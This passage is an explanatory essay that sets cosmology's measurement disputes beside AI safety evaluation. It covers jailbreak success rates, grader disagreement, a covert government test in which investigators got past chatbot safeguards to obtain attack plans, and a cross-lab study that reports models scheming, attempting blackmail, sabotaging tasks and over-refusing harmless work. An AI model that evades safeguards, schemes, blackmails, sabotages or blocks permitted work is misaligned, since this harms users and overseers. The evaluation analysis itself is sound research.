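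Removing data can make a test pass by making it less sensitive. To rule this out, the team shuffled the pattern of cuts around the sky, so that it removed about as much data but from the wrong places. The B-modes remained, which is good evidence that the original cut had removed the fault itself. An evaluator who drops suspicious items from an AI benchmark could do the same check by dropping an equal number at random.

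One of the 21 combinations of distance groups failed the null test by falling below the 1% threshold, although with 21 independent tests there is a 19% chance that at least one will. The B-modes also became significant again in a side test that included smaller angular scales. The main analysis already left those scales out because the effects of gas on the clumping of matter are hard to model there.

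### Splitting the data

A team can also look for errors by checking whether different parts of its data give the same answer. Stölzner, Wright and colleagues (2025), in a companion paper also titled *KiDS-Legacy*, split the catalog by distance, angular scale, region of the sky and galaxy color. For each split, they fitted the two parts with separate cosmological parameters and measured the disagreement in three ways. They calculated suspiciousness, which doesn't depend on the width of the prior, and examined the differences between the two sets of parameters. They also used each part to predict the other and checked whether the real measurements looked like the predictions.

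The split by distance was the most informative. Every distance group measures the same universe, so if one group gives a very different S8 from the rest, the most likely cause is an error in its redshifts. One distance group differed from the others by up to 3σ in KiDS-1000, but no group differed by more than 1.39σ in the final catalog. Leaving out one group at a time moved the KiDS-1000 result by up to 1.8σ and the new one by at most 0.24σ. The two analyses drew the boundaries between groups differently, so these comparisons are only rough.

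The 3σ conflict inside KiDS-1000 was an early warning that pointed to a problem in the survey. It was about as large as the survey's conflict with Planck, which could equally have pointed to a problem in the standard model. AI evaluators can look for similar warnings by splitting a benchmark by topic, item source or grader before they compare their score with anyone else's. This method cannot find an error that affects all parts equally.

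The final catalog also had an inconsistency. An older statistic that many surveys use gave conflicting results at large and small angular scales. The team had already excluded it from the main analysis because it mixes scales that are hard to model. It gave an S8 of 0.825, so relying on it would not have brought the tension back.

### Old data with the new calibration

When the team unblinded its result, the size of the change from KiDS-1000 surprised it. Before unblinding, members had agreed that they would accept a difference this large, but they investigated anyway. They took the old KiDS-1000 galaxies and reran the analysis with one group of improvements at a time, measuring the distance from Planck in Σ8 after each step:

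| Data and method | Distance from Planck |
|---|---|
| KiDS-1000 galaxies, as analyzed in 2023 | 2.9σ |
| Same galaxies, new method of calibrating redshifts | 2.1σ |
| Same galaxies, with a larger set of calibrating spectra and new distance groups | 1.6σ |
| Newly processed images of the same part of the sky | 1.2σ |
| Adding the most distant galaxies and a new model of how galaxies align | 1.4σ |
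| Adding the new part of the sky | 0.7σ |

The first two changes account for 1.3σ of the 2.2σ drop. They altered only how the team sorted the galaxies and calibrated their redshifts, not the original images, so this part of the old tension was a systematic error. The last step accounts for about 0.7σ, which looks like chance. The new part of the sky happened to give a higher value than the old part. The exact shares depend on the order of the steps, because one improvement can change the effect of another.

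The new calibration could also be wrong, so the team checked it with a second method. Galaxies at the same distance cluster together on the sky, so the team could estimate distances from clustering with galaxies of known redshift. Using this method changed Σ8 by only 0.01σ. Calibrating with an older set of simulated galaxies raised Σ8 by 1.25σ, even though it changed the average redshift of any group by at most 0.016. The team preferred the newer simulations because the older ones end at a redshift of 1.4 and the survey extends to 2. That is a good reason, but the result evidently still depends on getting redshifts right to within a percent or two.

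The team did not change its main analysis after this investigation. That matters because the team might never have looked so hard at a result that matched the old one, and correcting only surprising results would bring back the bias that blinding is meant to prevent. After unblinding, the team did find that a typing error had fed uncalibrated shapes into a side test. It corrected the error and reported the correction, and the test's agreement with the main result improved from 0.3σ to 0.15σ.

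AI developers that have stored a model's answers can reanalyze them in the same way, using a new grader to measure how much of a score change comes from grading. Testing a new scaffold also requires access to the old model, and outside evaluators often lose that access when a company withdraws the model.

### The survey that still disagrees

The Dark Energy Survey (DES) has also published its final lensing analysis, based on six years of observations. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) used the shapes of 140 million galaxies and the positions of 9 million others, across about 5,000 square degrees, to measure S8 as 0.789 ± 0.012. DES used blinding too, but shifted the measured patterns to match a randomly chosen model of the universe instead of altering the catalog.

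This value is 2.6σ below the one from the microwave background, but the disagreement across all the parameters the two datasets share is only 1.8σ. Adding supernovae, galaxy clusters and other DES measurements raises this overall disagreement to 2.8σ, although Pantos and Perivolaropoulos calculate that the gap in S8 falls slightly, from 2.7σ to 2.4σ. Someone could use these figures to call the tension either serious or mild, which is a good reason to choose the measure in advance.

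DES and KiDS barely disagree with each other, although Pantos and Perivolaropoulos describe a "striking bifurcation" between DES, which conflicts with the microwave background, and KiDS, which doesn't. By the simple rule, their values of 0.815 and 0.789 are about 1.1σ apart, a gap that chance would produce more than a quarter of the time. KiDS is close enough to the expected value to count as consistent with it, while DES, which has smaller error bars, is just far enough away to count as in conflict. Similarly, two AI laboratories that test a model against a danger threshold can report a pass and a failure even though their results barely differ.

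S8 also depends on how researchers model the small-scale behavior of matter. Black holes, for example, blow gas out of clumps of matter and smooth them. The main analysis of an earlier DES release gave 0.776 ± 0.017. A reanalysis that added data on hot gas and allowed for stronger smoothing gave 0.823. Another, which used a different theory of how clumps grow, gave 0.833 ± 0.032. The three analyses used largely the same observations, but the spread in their results is bigger than the gap between DES and the microwave background. Modeling choices therefore affect S8 much as elicitation affects the results of AI evaluations, and the published error bar usually reflects only one set of choices.

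Other ways of measuring clumpiness give different results. Counts of galaxy clusters from the X-ray telescope eROSITA give 0.86, above the expected value, while counts from the South Pole Telescope give 0.795. If new physics had slowed the growth of clumps, cosmologists would expect most methods to give low values.

### One calibration for every survey

In late 2026, Fisher, Lange and colleagues recalibrated the redshifts of four surveys with a single method (*Direct Photometric Redshift Calibration of Weak Lensing Surveys for the DESI DR2*). They used a well-studied patch of sky called COSMOS, where the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) has collected over 200,000 spectra. Astronomers tend to take spectra of bright galaxies, so the sample isn't representative. Fisher and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how likely each galaxy was to have been targeted for a spectrum,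 and gave more weight to the unlikely ones. They then reweighted the galaxies to match the ones each survey uses.

The biggest change was in the result from the Hyper Suprime-Cam survey (HSC), which uses a Japanese telescope in Hawaii. Its S8 rose from 0.776 ± 0.034 to 0.815 ± 0.018. HSC's original calibration was weak for its most distant galaxies, so its team used the lensing data to help estimate their redshifts. This placed the galaxies much farther away, which lowered S8. The new calibration also moves them farther away, but by much less. An independent calibration based on clustering agrees with the new one and had already raised HSC's S8 to 0.805.

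The KiDS value barely changed, from 0.815 to 0.808. This is a little surprising because the average redshift rose by between 0.02 and 0.06 in five of the survey's six distance groups. Fisher and colleagues explain that a minority of very distant galaxies raised the averages, while in several groups the new estimates put most galaxies slightly closer. The new method broadly confirmed the published redshifts for Year 3, an earlier DES release.

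Fisher and colleagues did not recalibrate DES Year 6, the one recent result that still disagrees. It includes fainter galaxies than Year 3, and their spectra are harder to get. In the most distant group, only 19% of the Year 6 calibration sample has spectra, compared with 39% in the new Year 3 calibration. The Year 6 redshifts could therefore contain an error, but nobody has found one, and the redshift problems in KiDS and HSC are not enough reason to assume one. The common calibration also ties all four surveys to one patch of sky. If that patch is unusual, their results will shift together, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. They include an estimate of this effect in their uncertainties.

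### Two routes to the Hubble constant

The second disagreement is over the Hubble constant, H0, the present expansion rate of the universe. It is measured in kilometers per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light-years). If H0 is 70, galaxies recede 70 kilometers per second faster for every additional megaparsec of distance from us.

The direct route is to measure the distances and speeds of galaxies. Speeds are easy to get from redshifts. Distances are difficult because geometry works only for fairly close objects, so astronomers use a chain of methods known as the distance ladder. The best-known version, from the SH0ES team, has three steps:

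1. Geometry gives the distances of a few nearby objects. The methods include parallax (the apparent shift of a star as the Earth orbits the Sun), the orbits of paired stars that eclipse each other, and the motion of gas clouds around a black hole in the galaxy NGC 4258.
2. These distances reveal the true brightness of Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period depends on their brightness. Astronomers can then work out the distance of any galaxy in which they can see Cepheids.
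3. Some of those galaxies have also hosted Type Ia supernovae, explosions of nearly uniform brightness. Once astronomers know that brightness, they can use supernovae to measure galaxies far enough away for cosmic expansion to dominate their motion.

An error at any step carries through to the final answer.

The other route starts from the microwave background. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left spots in it with a characteristic size. The standard cosmological model predicts their true size, and maps of the sky show how large they appear. The two sizes give the distance the light has traveled, and the model then gives the expansion rate today. The result is very precise, but every step after the map depends on the model. If the early universe contained something the model omits, the result could be wrong even if the maps were perfect.

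### The distance network

By 2025, many teams had measured H0 using different kinds of stars, galaxies and supernovae, and they disagreed about which kinds to trust. Their results were also not independent, because many used the same nearby objects to set the distance scale. Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025) set out to combine these results in *The Local Distance Network*.

The organizers started by bringing together about 40 researchers in Bern in March 2025, including members of rival groups that used similar or identical methods. Others took part remotely. More than 90% of those invited accepted. When a group declined to take part in any form, the organizers used its published data anyway, so that no group could exclude its results by declining.

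The participants then voted on which methods were good enough for a baseline calculation, before calculating anything. The remaining methods went into variants that tested how much the choice of methods affected the result. The participants also agreed to publish the result whatever it was. These rules made it harder to choose methods for the answers they gave, but the process was not blind, since everyone already knew roughly what value each method had produced in the past.

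Next, they put the underlying measurements (the distances of the nearby objects, the brightness of each type of star, the supernovae) into one calculation that accounts for what the methods share, instead of averaging published values of H0. Suppose two methods each have an uncertainty of 2.0, of which 1.5 comes from a nearby galaxy they both rely on. Treating them as independent gives their average an uncertainty of 1.4. The correct figure is 1.8, because averaging does not reduce the shared part.

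Finally, they recalculated H0 with individual methods left out. Removing either the Cepheids or the main alternative, red giant stars that all reach the same maximum brightness, had little effect. Replacing the Type Ia supernovae with methods based on whole galaxies doubled the uncertainty but moved H0 by less than 0.1. Four collections of supernova data gave consistent answers. If any one method had a large error, removing it would have changed H0 noticeably.

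The baseline result was 73.50 ± 0.81, while the combined data of Planck and the two ground-based telescopes give 67.24 ± 0.35. The simple rule gives:

N = (73.50 − 67.24) / √(0.81² + 0.35²) = 6.26 / 0.88 = 7.1σ

If the uncertainties are right and follow a bell curve, chance would produce such a gap about once in a trillion tries, so it is hardly worth considering as an explanation. For a hidden error to bring the gap down to 2σ, it would have to be about 3.0, which would raise the combined uncertainty from 0.88 to 3.13. That is almost four times the total uncertainty that Casertano and colleagues give for their result.

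The low value has some independent support. Without using the microwave background maps, cosmologists can combine the amounts of light elements from the first minutes of the universe with the imprint that the same sound waves left on the distribution of galaxies. This gives 68.51 ± 0.58, 5.0σ below the network's value, so an error in the microwave background maps can't be the whole explanation. But this method also relies on the standard model's account of the early universe, so it cannot rule out a fault in the model.

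AI evaluators could copy most of this procedure. Rival laboratories could agree on a baseline set of tasks, scaffolds and graders before running anything, pool results item by item, drop each component in turn, and commit to publishing the results. Pooling item by item would matter most when the laboratories had used some of the same questions or the same grading model.

### The case for a lower value

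Some astronomers think the direct value is too high. In 2025, Wendy Freedman's group at the University of Chicago, which runs the Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program, reported a value of about 70.4, with a combined uncertainty of about 1.9, from red giants observed with the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes. That is only 1.6σ above the microwave background value. The group holds that its measurements are consistent with the standard model and don't require new physics. Another dissenting analysis gives 71.1 ± 1.4, which by the simple rule is 2.7σ above the microwave background value.

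These results weaken the case for a 7.1σ conflict less than they might seem to. Both have larger uncertainties than the network's value, and a less precise measurement is compatible with a wider range of values. If the errors were independent, both results would also be only about 1.5σ below the network's value, though they aren't fully independent because the analyses share some of the same stars and galaxies. The Chicago result is therefore compatible with the standard model but isn't strong evidence for it.

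Still, the dissenters may be right that the network's uncertainty is too small. The leave-one-out tests make it unlikely that Cepheids alone are to blame, since the result hardly changes without them. Adam Riess, who leads SH0ES, attributes most of the Chicago difference to the small number of supernovae in that group's sample. If he is right, the two values should converge as the Chicago sample grows.

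Several unrelated errors could still all be pushing the direct value upwards. Casertano and colleagues consider this increasingly unlikely, because different methods would need different errors of about the same size. A single error that affects every method would be more worrying, since leaving methods out one by one would not expose it. The network reduces this risk by using several kinds of geometric measurement at its base and including a few methods that do not use the ladder.

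### Why cosmologists have not replaced the standard model

A 7σ disagreement is not enough on its own to reject ΛCDM, because the theory also accounts for the detailed pattern of the microwave background, the amounts of light elements, the distances of supernovae and the way galaxies cluster. Any replacement has to explain all of these at least as well and give a higher H0.

That is very hard, because a change that fixes one number usually makes another worse. The most obvious way to raise the value of H0 inferred from the microwave background is to shorten the distance the early sound waves travelled, for example by adding a brief burst of extra energy before the light escaped. These models generally need more matter to keep fitting the microwave background, which makes the universe clumpier. They therefore predict a higher S8, which worsens the disagreement with DES.

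Measurements of the recent universe constrain explanations that change that period instead. Abbott and colleagues fitted their lensing data and the microwave background together with galaxy clusters, supernovae, and the imprint of the sound waves on galaxies. Under the standard model, the joint fit gives an H0 of about 68.3, about 6σ below the distance network's value. Letting dark energy depart from a constant value in a simple way did not significantly improve the fit to the combined data.

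A more flexible theory can also make a tension disappear without explaining it. When dark energy can vary in this way, the disagreement between the DES lensing data and the microwave background falls from 1.8σ to 1.3σ. The DES value of S8 drops slightly, to 0.782, rather than moving towards the expected value, and its error bar grows from 0.012 to about 0.02. The tension shrinks because the more flexible model makes less precise predictions, and the lensing data themselves support that model by only 0.9σ.

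The case for replacing ΛCDM would be strong if a rival fitted both values of H0 without widening the uncertainties, explained everything ΛCDM explains, and made a new prediction that later observations confirmed. No proposal has done this. The history of S8 is also a reason for patience. Anyone who had changed the theory of gravity in 2021 to fit the KiDS-1000 value would have been fitting it largely to a mistake about the distances of galaxies.

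The philosopher Chris Smeenk argues in *Trouble with Hubble* that cosmologists have a duty to resolve discrepancies like this one. They use the standard model as a measuring tool as well as a theory, because they need it to calculate an expansion rate from spots on a map of the sky. As long as two careful measurements of that rate disagree, either one of them contains a large undiscovered error or the model is faulty. If the model is faulty, nobody yet knows which other results it has distorted.

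## Misuse safeguards: why reported failure rates differ

AI developers train their models to refuse requests that would help someone cause serious harm, and many add filters and account checks. Testers try to get past these safeguards to measure how often they fail, and their results can differ widely. In 2026 one developer reviewed a covert test of its chatbot and found fault with fewer than 1% of the answers, while the investigators who ran the test concluded that the safeguards had failed. As with the disagreement over how fast the universe is expanding, the cause could be the measurements or an assumption behind them.

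### How testers calculate a failure rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer from a model. To calculate it, testers choose a set of harmful requests, how many times to try each one, a rule for combining the tries, and a grader. Changing any of these can change the rate, even if the model stays the same.

The rule for combining tries can make a very large difference. Suppose every try has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. If testers try each request once, the attack success rate is 5%. If they try each request ten times and count it as a success when any try works, the rate is

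1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 1 − 0.60 = 40%

Both figures are correct descriptions of the same model. However, a reader who knows only the 5% figure can't convert it into the other one, because the result depends on how the successes are spread across the requests. These invented cases all have the same one-try rate:

| Chance of success on each try | Rate with one try | Rate with ten tries |
|---|---|---|
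| 5% for every request | 5% | 40% |
| 50% for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 5% | 10% |
| 100% for one request in twenty, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% |

Ten independent tries give an attacker at most the 40% chance of success shown in the top row. An attacker who learns from each refusal could exceed 40%, because later tries would be more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

The spread depends partly on temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At the lowest temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a request achieves little. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested this on 100 harmful requests. Raising the temperature hardly changed the average one-try success rate, except at the highest settings, but it spread the chances for individual requests over a much wider range of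 values. Two laboratories could therefore agree on the one-try rate and disagree about the ten-try rate only because they used different temperatures.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which testers can define only by stating a threat model. In their scheme, the threat model specifies what counts as a harmful answer, which requests attackers are likely to make, and what resources and information attackers have. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. No sample size would make that comparison fair, nor would it make a one-try rate comparable with a ten-try rate.

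### One model under six setups

Testers who agree on all of this can still get different results because of technical choices they seldom report. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack on one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied details such as conversation formatting and the model's numerical precision. In the five setups that kept the system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, although a competent researcher might have chosen any of them. Without the system message, the rate dropped to 47%.

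The five scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, a rough estimate of the uncertainty these choices add. Sampling error is often no larger than that. Most safety datasets contain between 100 and 500 requests, and with 150 requests a score of 77% has a standard error of 3.4 points. By a simple calculation, two laboratories that each used 150 different requests would need scores about 10 points apart to reach a 2σ tension if sampling were the only source of error. Including the uncertainty from technical choices raises that to about 18 points. Some studies that Beyer and colleagues reviewed used as few as 40 requests, which would increase the uncertainty further.

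The 47% result arguably comes from a different system, because the model was tested without its system message. A company that always includes the message should use the higher figures, while someone who downloads the model and runs it without one should use the 47% figure.

The requests are another source of disagreement. Beyer and colleagues point out that AdvBench, a widely used set, contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, so a model can "fail" by following its developer's policy. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, reduced this problem by basing its requests on rules that several developers shared. Leaked requests are a problem here too, because a model trained on them looks safer than it is.

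### How far graders agree

Most testers use another AI model as the grader, because people can't read thousands of answers quickly. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three such graders: LlamaGuard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The graders judged five small open models' answers to 346 harmful questions. The five models answered each question with no documents to consult, and again with three different kinds of document.

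Most of the answers were harmless, so even graders that flagged answers at random would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48. Together with the share of answers that each grader flagged, these values imply that LlamaGuard and WildGuard gave the same verdict on about 90% of answers. But of the answers that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only about 56%. For the pairs that included ShieldGemma, that share was only about 40%.

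The overall rates hide much of this disagreement:

| Type of request | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Fraud and scams | 15% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Financial crimes | 17% | 0.8% | 23% |
| Cyberattacks | 24% | 4% | 22% |
| Chemical weapons | 16% | 33% | 19% |

ShieldGemma checks answers against policies on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, none of which specifically covers fraud. The near-zero failure rate it gives for fraud therefore probably reflects a narrower definition of harm rather than poor detection. If two laboratories tested the same bank chatbot, the one using ShieldGemma could report almost no failures while the one using WildGuard reported 16%.

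Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that the broad trends stayed much the same whichever grader they used. Changing the documents had a much larger effect. Llama-3.1-8B answered 41% of the harmful questions correctly when the documents included one that contained the answer, and 6% without documents. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 16% without documents to 83% with the answer included. By the graders' majority verdict, Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe with them. No correction for grader error would have predicted this reversal, so a company that connects a chatbot to its own files needs a safety test that includes files.

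Rankings held up only partly when Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, changed graders. Their benchmark measures accidents rather than deliberate misuse. An AI agent works on a harmless task using a "skill", a downloadable package of instructions and code, that carries a hidden risk. On 124 tasks where the risk depended on context, the three graders found these rates of unsafe action:

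| Model tested | Graded by GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Graded by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Graded by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.1% | 38.7% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 33.9% | 39.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 33.1% | 25.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 25.8% | 21.8% |

Every grader put Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 above the other two models. But the top two changed places when Gemini 3 Flash graded, and the bottom two tied under both alternative graders. The ranking was never very reliable, because a gap of 4 points is only five tasks out of 124.

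Liu and colleagues read through the disagreements and found that many were plain mistakes. They had told the graders to count an attempted forbidden action as unsafe even if it failed, but Claude Haiku 4.5 often counted such attempts as harmless. Gemini 3 Flash made 64.5% of its judgments without using tools, and so without opening the files that held the evidence. It agreed with GPT-5.1 Codex Mini much more often when it did use tools. Better instructions and a check that the grader has opened the files could prevent many of these mistakes. Graders can also disagree because a written rule is ambiguous, which is harder to fix.

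A grader's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 3% of the harmless answers. The reported failure rate will be 3.9%, and about three quarters of the flagged answers will be false alarms. If testers have people check a sample of the answers, they can estimate both of the grader's error rates and use them to calculate the true rate of about 1%. Repeated tries inflate the reported rate further. If this grader judged ten tries at each request and any flag counted as a failure, a model that never fails would have a reported failure rate of 26%, assuming the grader's mistakes were independent.

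A low failure rate can also come from excessive caution. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of safety instructions before it began work. Its rate of unsafe actions across the whole benchmark fell from 20.5% to 7.2%, but the model also blocked 60% of a separate set of 40 harmless tasks. Failure rates are hard to compare unless testers also report how often each system refuses harmless work.

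### The covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, took a very different approach by having investigators pose as ordinary users of the four most popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). It ran the tests in spring 2026 without the companies' knowledge. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb attack and the other two to attacks on the electrical grid. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot supplied information that GAO judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack. The report does not identify which chatbot received which scenario.

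The investigators used experts and real-world checks instead of an AI grader. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, located suggested materials and visited suggested places. They counted a plan as viable if someone could probably carry it out using what the chatbot had supplied. They built no device and could not verify every step. Some of the plans contained mistakes, such as scheduling an attack on a convention center for a date when it had no event.

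Every chatbot refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that GAO describes only as common.

These results are hard to compare with refusal rates from the developers, who have often reported on only part of the problem. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Google had published tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place, while Anthropic had published tests of Claude 3 and 3.5 only for versions that refused less. OpenAI had published both kinds for its o1 model. A refusal rate shows how often a safeguard works, but the harm from a failure also depends on how much the model knows. The covert tests measured both safeguards and knowledge, since the investigators needed information that was accurate as well as uncensored.

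In a letter to GAO, which Brinsa summarizes, OpenAI reported that three of the 325 ChatGPT responses it reviewed from the exercise fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of 0.9%. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports a similar argument from a company it does not name. The company said that of more than 300 prompts, a third got harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO accepted that the safeguards had often worked, but replied, "We got the nefarious information that we were after."

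### Grading or the assumed attacker

Much of the contrast between 0.9% and a complete failure arises because OpenAI counted responses and GAO counted whole attempts to get a plan. If every response had an independent 0.9% chance of failing, an attacker who collected 325 responses would have a 95% chance of getting at least one failure. Responses in a conversation are not independent, so the 95% is only an illustration. But it shows that a very low failure rate per response offers little protection against somebody who keeps asking.

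The two sides also graded differently. OpenAI compared individual responses with its policy, while the investigators and their experts asked whether the information together formed a workable plan. Someone could assemble such a plan from answers that are each acceptable on their own. OpenAI and GAO could find out whether this happened by applying both grading rules to the same transcripts. If the dangerous information came from the three faulty responses, the two sides agree about what ChatGPT did wrong and differ only in how they count it. If it came from the other 322, OpenAI's policy allows answers that are dangerous in combination, and enforcing that policy more strictly would not help.

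Grading can't explain why, in the same tests, improvised prompts succeeded where prewritten ones failed. The investigators began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organization MITRE and academic studies. According to Brinsa, these failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then pursued the same goals by adapting each message to the chatbot's previous answers, and succeeded on all four. If they had stopped after the prewritten prompts, they could have reported an attack success rate of zero.

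The change of approach was not a controlled experiment, because improvising also gave the investigators more tries, and they paid for upgraded accounts on three of the services. The accounts may have mattered in at least one case, since Brinsa reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, applies different moderation rules to paying American users. Still, a real attacker could also persist, adapt and pay for an account, and a fixed list of prompts leaves these out. Beyer and colleagues similarly criticize the standard datasets for consisting mostly of short, single messages in English, although there are signs that models become less robust over longer conversations.

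The developers' safeguards also rely heavily on what a user appears to want. OpenAI's policy is for its models to refuse when the context points to illegal intent, even if the same information would otherwise be acceptable. This is reasonable, since chemists and electrical engineers need dangerous information for legitimate work. But the user supplies most of the context, and Anthropic acknowledged in its letter that a determined tester who misrepresents the purpose of a request can sometimes succeed. A test made up of openly harmful requests will therefore overestimate how well such a safeguard works against users who lie about their purpose.

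Some real attackers are persistent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts to use Claude for conventional weapons and biological misuse. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attackers are. The company also relies on more than refusals. It told GAO that it assumes any single safeguard can fail, so it adds others behind it. In the covert tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended.

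The tests provide much less information about how likely an attack is to succeed. With four successes in four attempts, the true success rate for attempts like these could be as low as about 47% (a one-sided 95% limit, treating the attempts as independent). Each chatbot faced only one scenario, so the results can't be used to rank the products. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their systems since the spring. Because every attempt used a chatbot, the tests did not measure uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and says the danger is speed, because plans take hours rather than weeks or months. Measuring that difference would require a comparison group of investigators working without AI.

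The technical settings and the graders' mistakes are calibration problems, which testers can address by running several setups, having people check a sample of the grades, and publishing the results for each request so that others can convert between failure rates for one try and for ten. How many tries should count, and whether the requests should be openly harmful or deceptive, are different kinds of questions because the answers depend on how patient the attacker is and whether they would lie. A developer that uses refusals of blunt, single messages as evidence of safety against a patient, deceptive attacker is relying on the wrong threat model, even if every refusal was graded correctly.

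## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Developers usually test their own models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a good score reflects the model or the developer's choice of test. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI called the exchange the first of its kind. Both companies have since replaced those models, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons the results differed still affect safety tests.

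### Two sets of tests

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can work with reasoning on or off, and OpenAI usually left it on. Its tests covered four subjects:

- **Instruction conflicts:** whether a model keeps to its system message when a user tries to override it.
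- **Jailbreaks:** whether tricks in the wording of a request get past a model's training.
- **Hallucination:** whether a model states falsehoods as fact.
- **Scheming:** whether a model lies, cheats or deliberately underperforms to reach a goal.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summarizes Anthropic's side. AI agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with each model. Researchers also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. An investigator agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, with about 100 turns per investigation.

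Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the trained models rather than the products customers used.

| Subject | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction conflicts | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 1.000 at protecting a password; Claude slightly ahead of o3 when user and system message conflicted | No matching test | None possible |
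| Resistance to misuse | All the reasoning models strong; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 weaker | o3 and Claude strong; o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much weaker | Conflict over o4-mini |
| Hallucination and refusal | Claude declined up to 70% of factual questions; o3 declined far fewer and made more errors | o3 refused wrongly in about 4% of extreme cases, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | Different kinds of refusal |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily) | No test | Present in all models; Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 most often endorsed delusions | None possible |
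| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 lowest; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini higher | o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures; every model would attempt blackmail in some scenarios | Agreement that o3 did better than Opus 4 |

Each company reported a result that favored the other's models. Anthropic rated an OpenAI model above its own most capable one, and OpenAI found Claude slightly better than o3 at following the system message. These findings deserve extra weight because the companies had no commercial reason to want them.

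### The conflict over o4-mini

OpenAI's main jailbreak test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. o4-mini scored slightly better than the Claude models, but OpenAI attributed most of the lead to grader errors. Anthropic found o4-mini "much more willing" than Claude or o3 to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request.

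Both findings may be right. Anthropic's simulated users could talk to the model at length, sometimes under a permissive system message, while OpenAI's test relied on prepared, disguised requests. Anyone who builds a product on a model can write its system message, so Anthropic's conditions are realistic for a malicious developer but less so for someone typing into ChatGPT. Control of the system message can't be the whole explanation, because a few of OpenAI's disguises also tampered with it. To settle the question, the companies would have to run both sets of attacks on o4-mini and grade the answers by the same rule.

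A summary can easily leave out the conflict. VentureBeat, for example, reported that both companies found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to jailbreaks, which fairly describes OpenAI's results but not Anthropic's.

### How much the scheming test could show

OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research built 13 situations in which an agent could gain by misbehaving. In one, the agent gets access to a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, and then finds that the tool would give a much better result. OpenAI ran each situation 100 times per model and averaged the rates of scheming. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that every model's average was below 25%.

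With 1,300 runs per model, sampling error in these 13 situations is only about one point. The uncertainty about how a model behaves in other situations is much larger, because OpenAI found that the rates varied strongly between situations. If their standard deviation were 30 points, for example, the average over 13 situations would have a standard error of 30/√13, or about 8 points. Two models would then need averages roughly 17 to 24 points apart to reach a 2σ difference. (The lower figure assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' rates.) Since all the averages were below 25%, the test could hardly rank the models.

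Anthropic also measured how often models succeeded at secretly sabotaging a task. Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they were better at complex tasks in general. After Anthropic adjusted for general ability, o4-mini looked relatively effective at sabotage. The unadjusted rate is useful for estimating how much damage a model could do, and the adjusted rate for judging whether it is better at avoiding detection than its general ability would suggest.

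### When declining to answer is better

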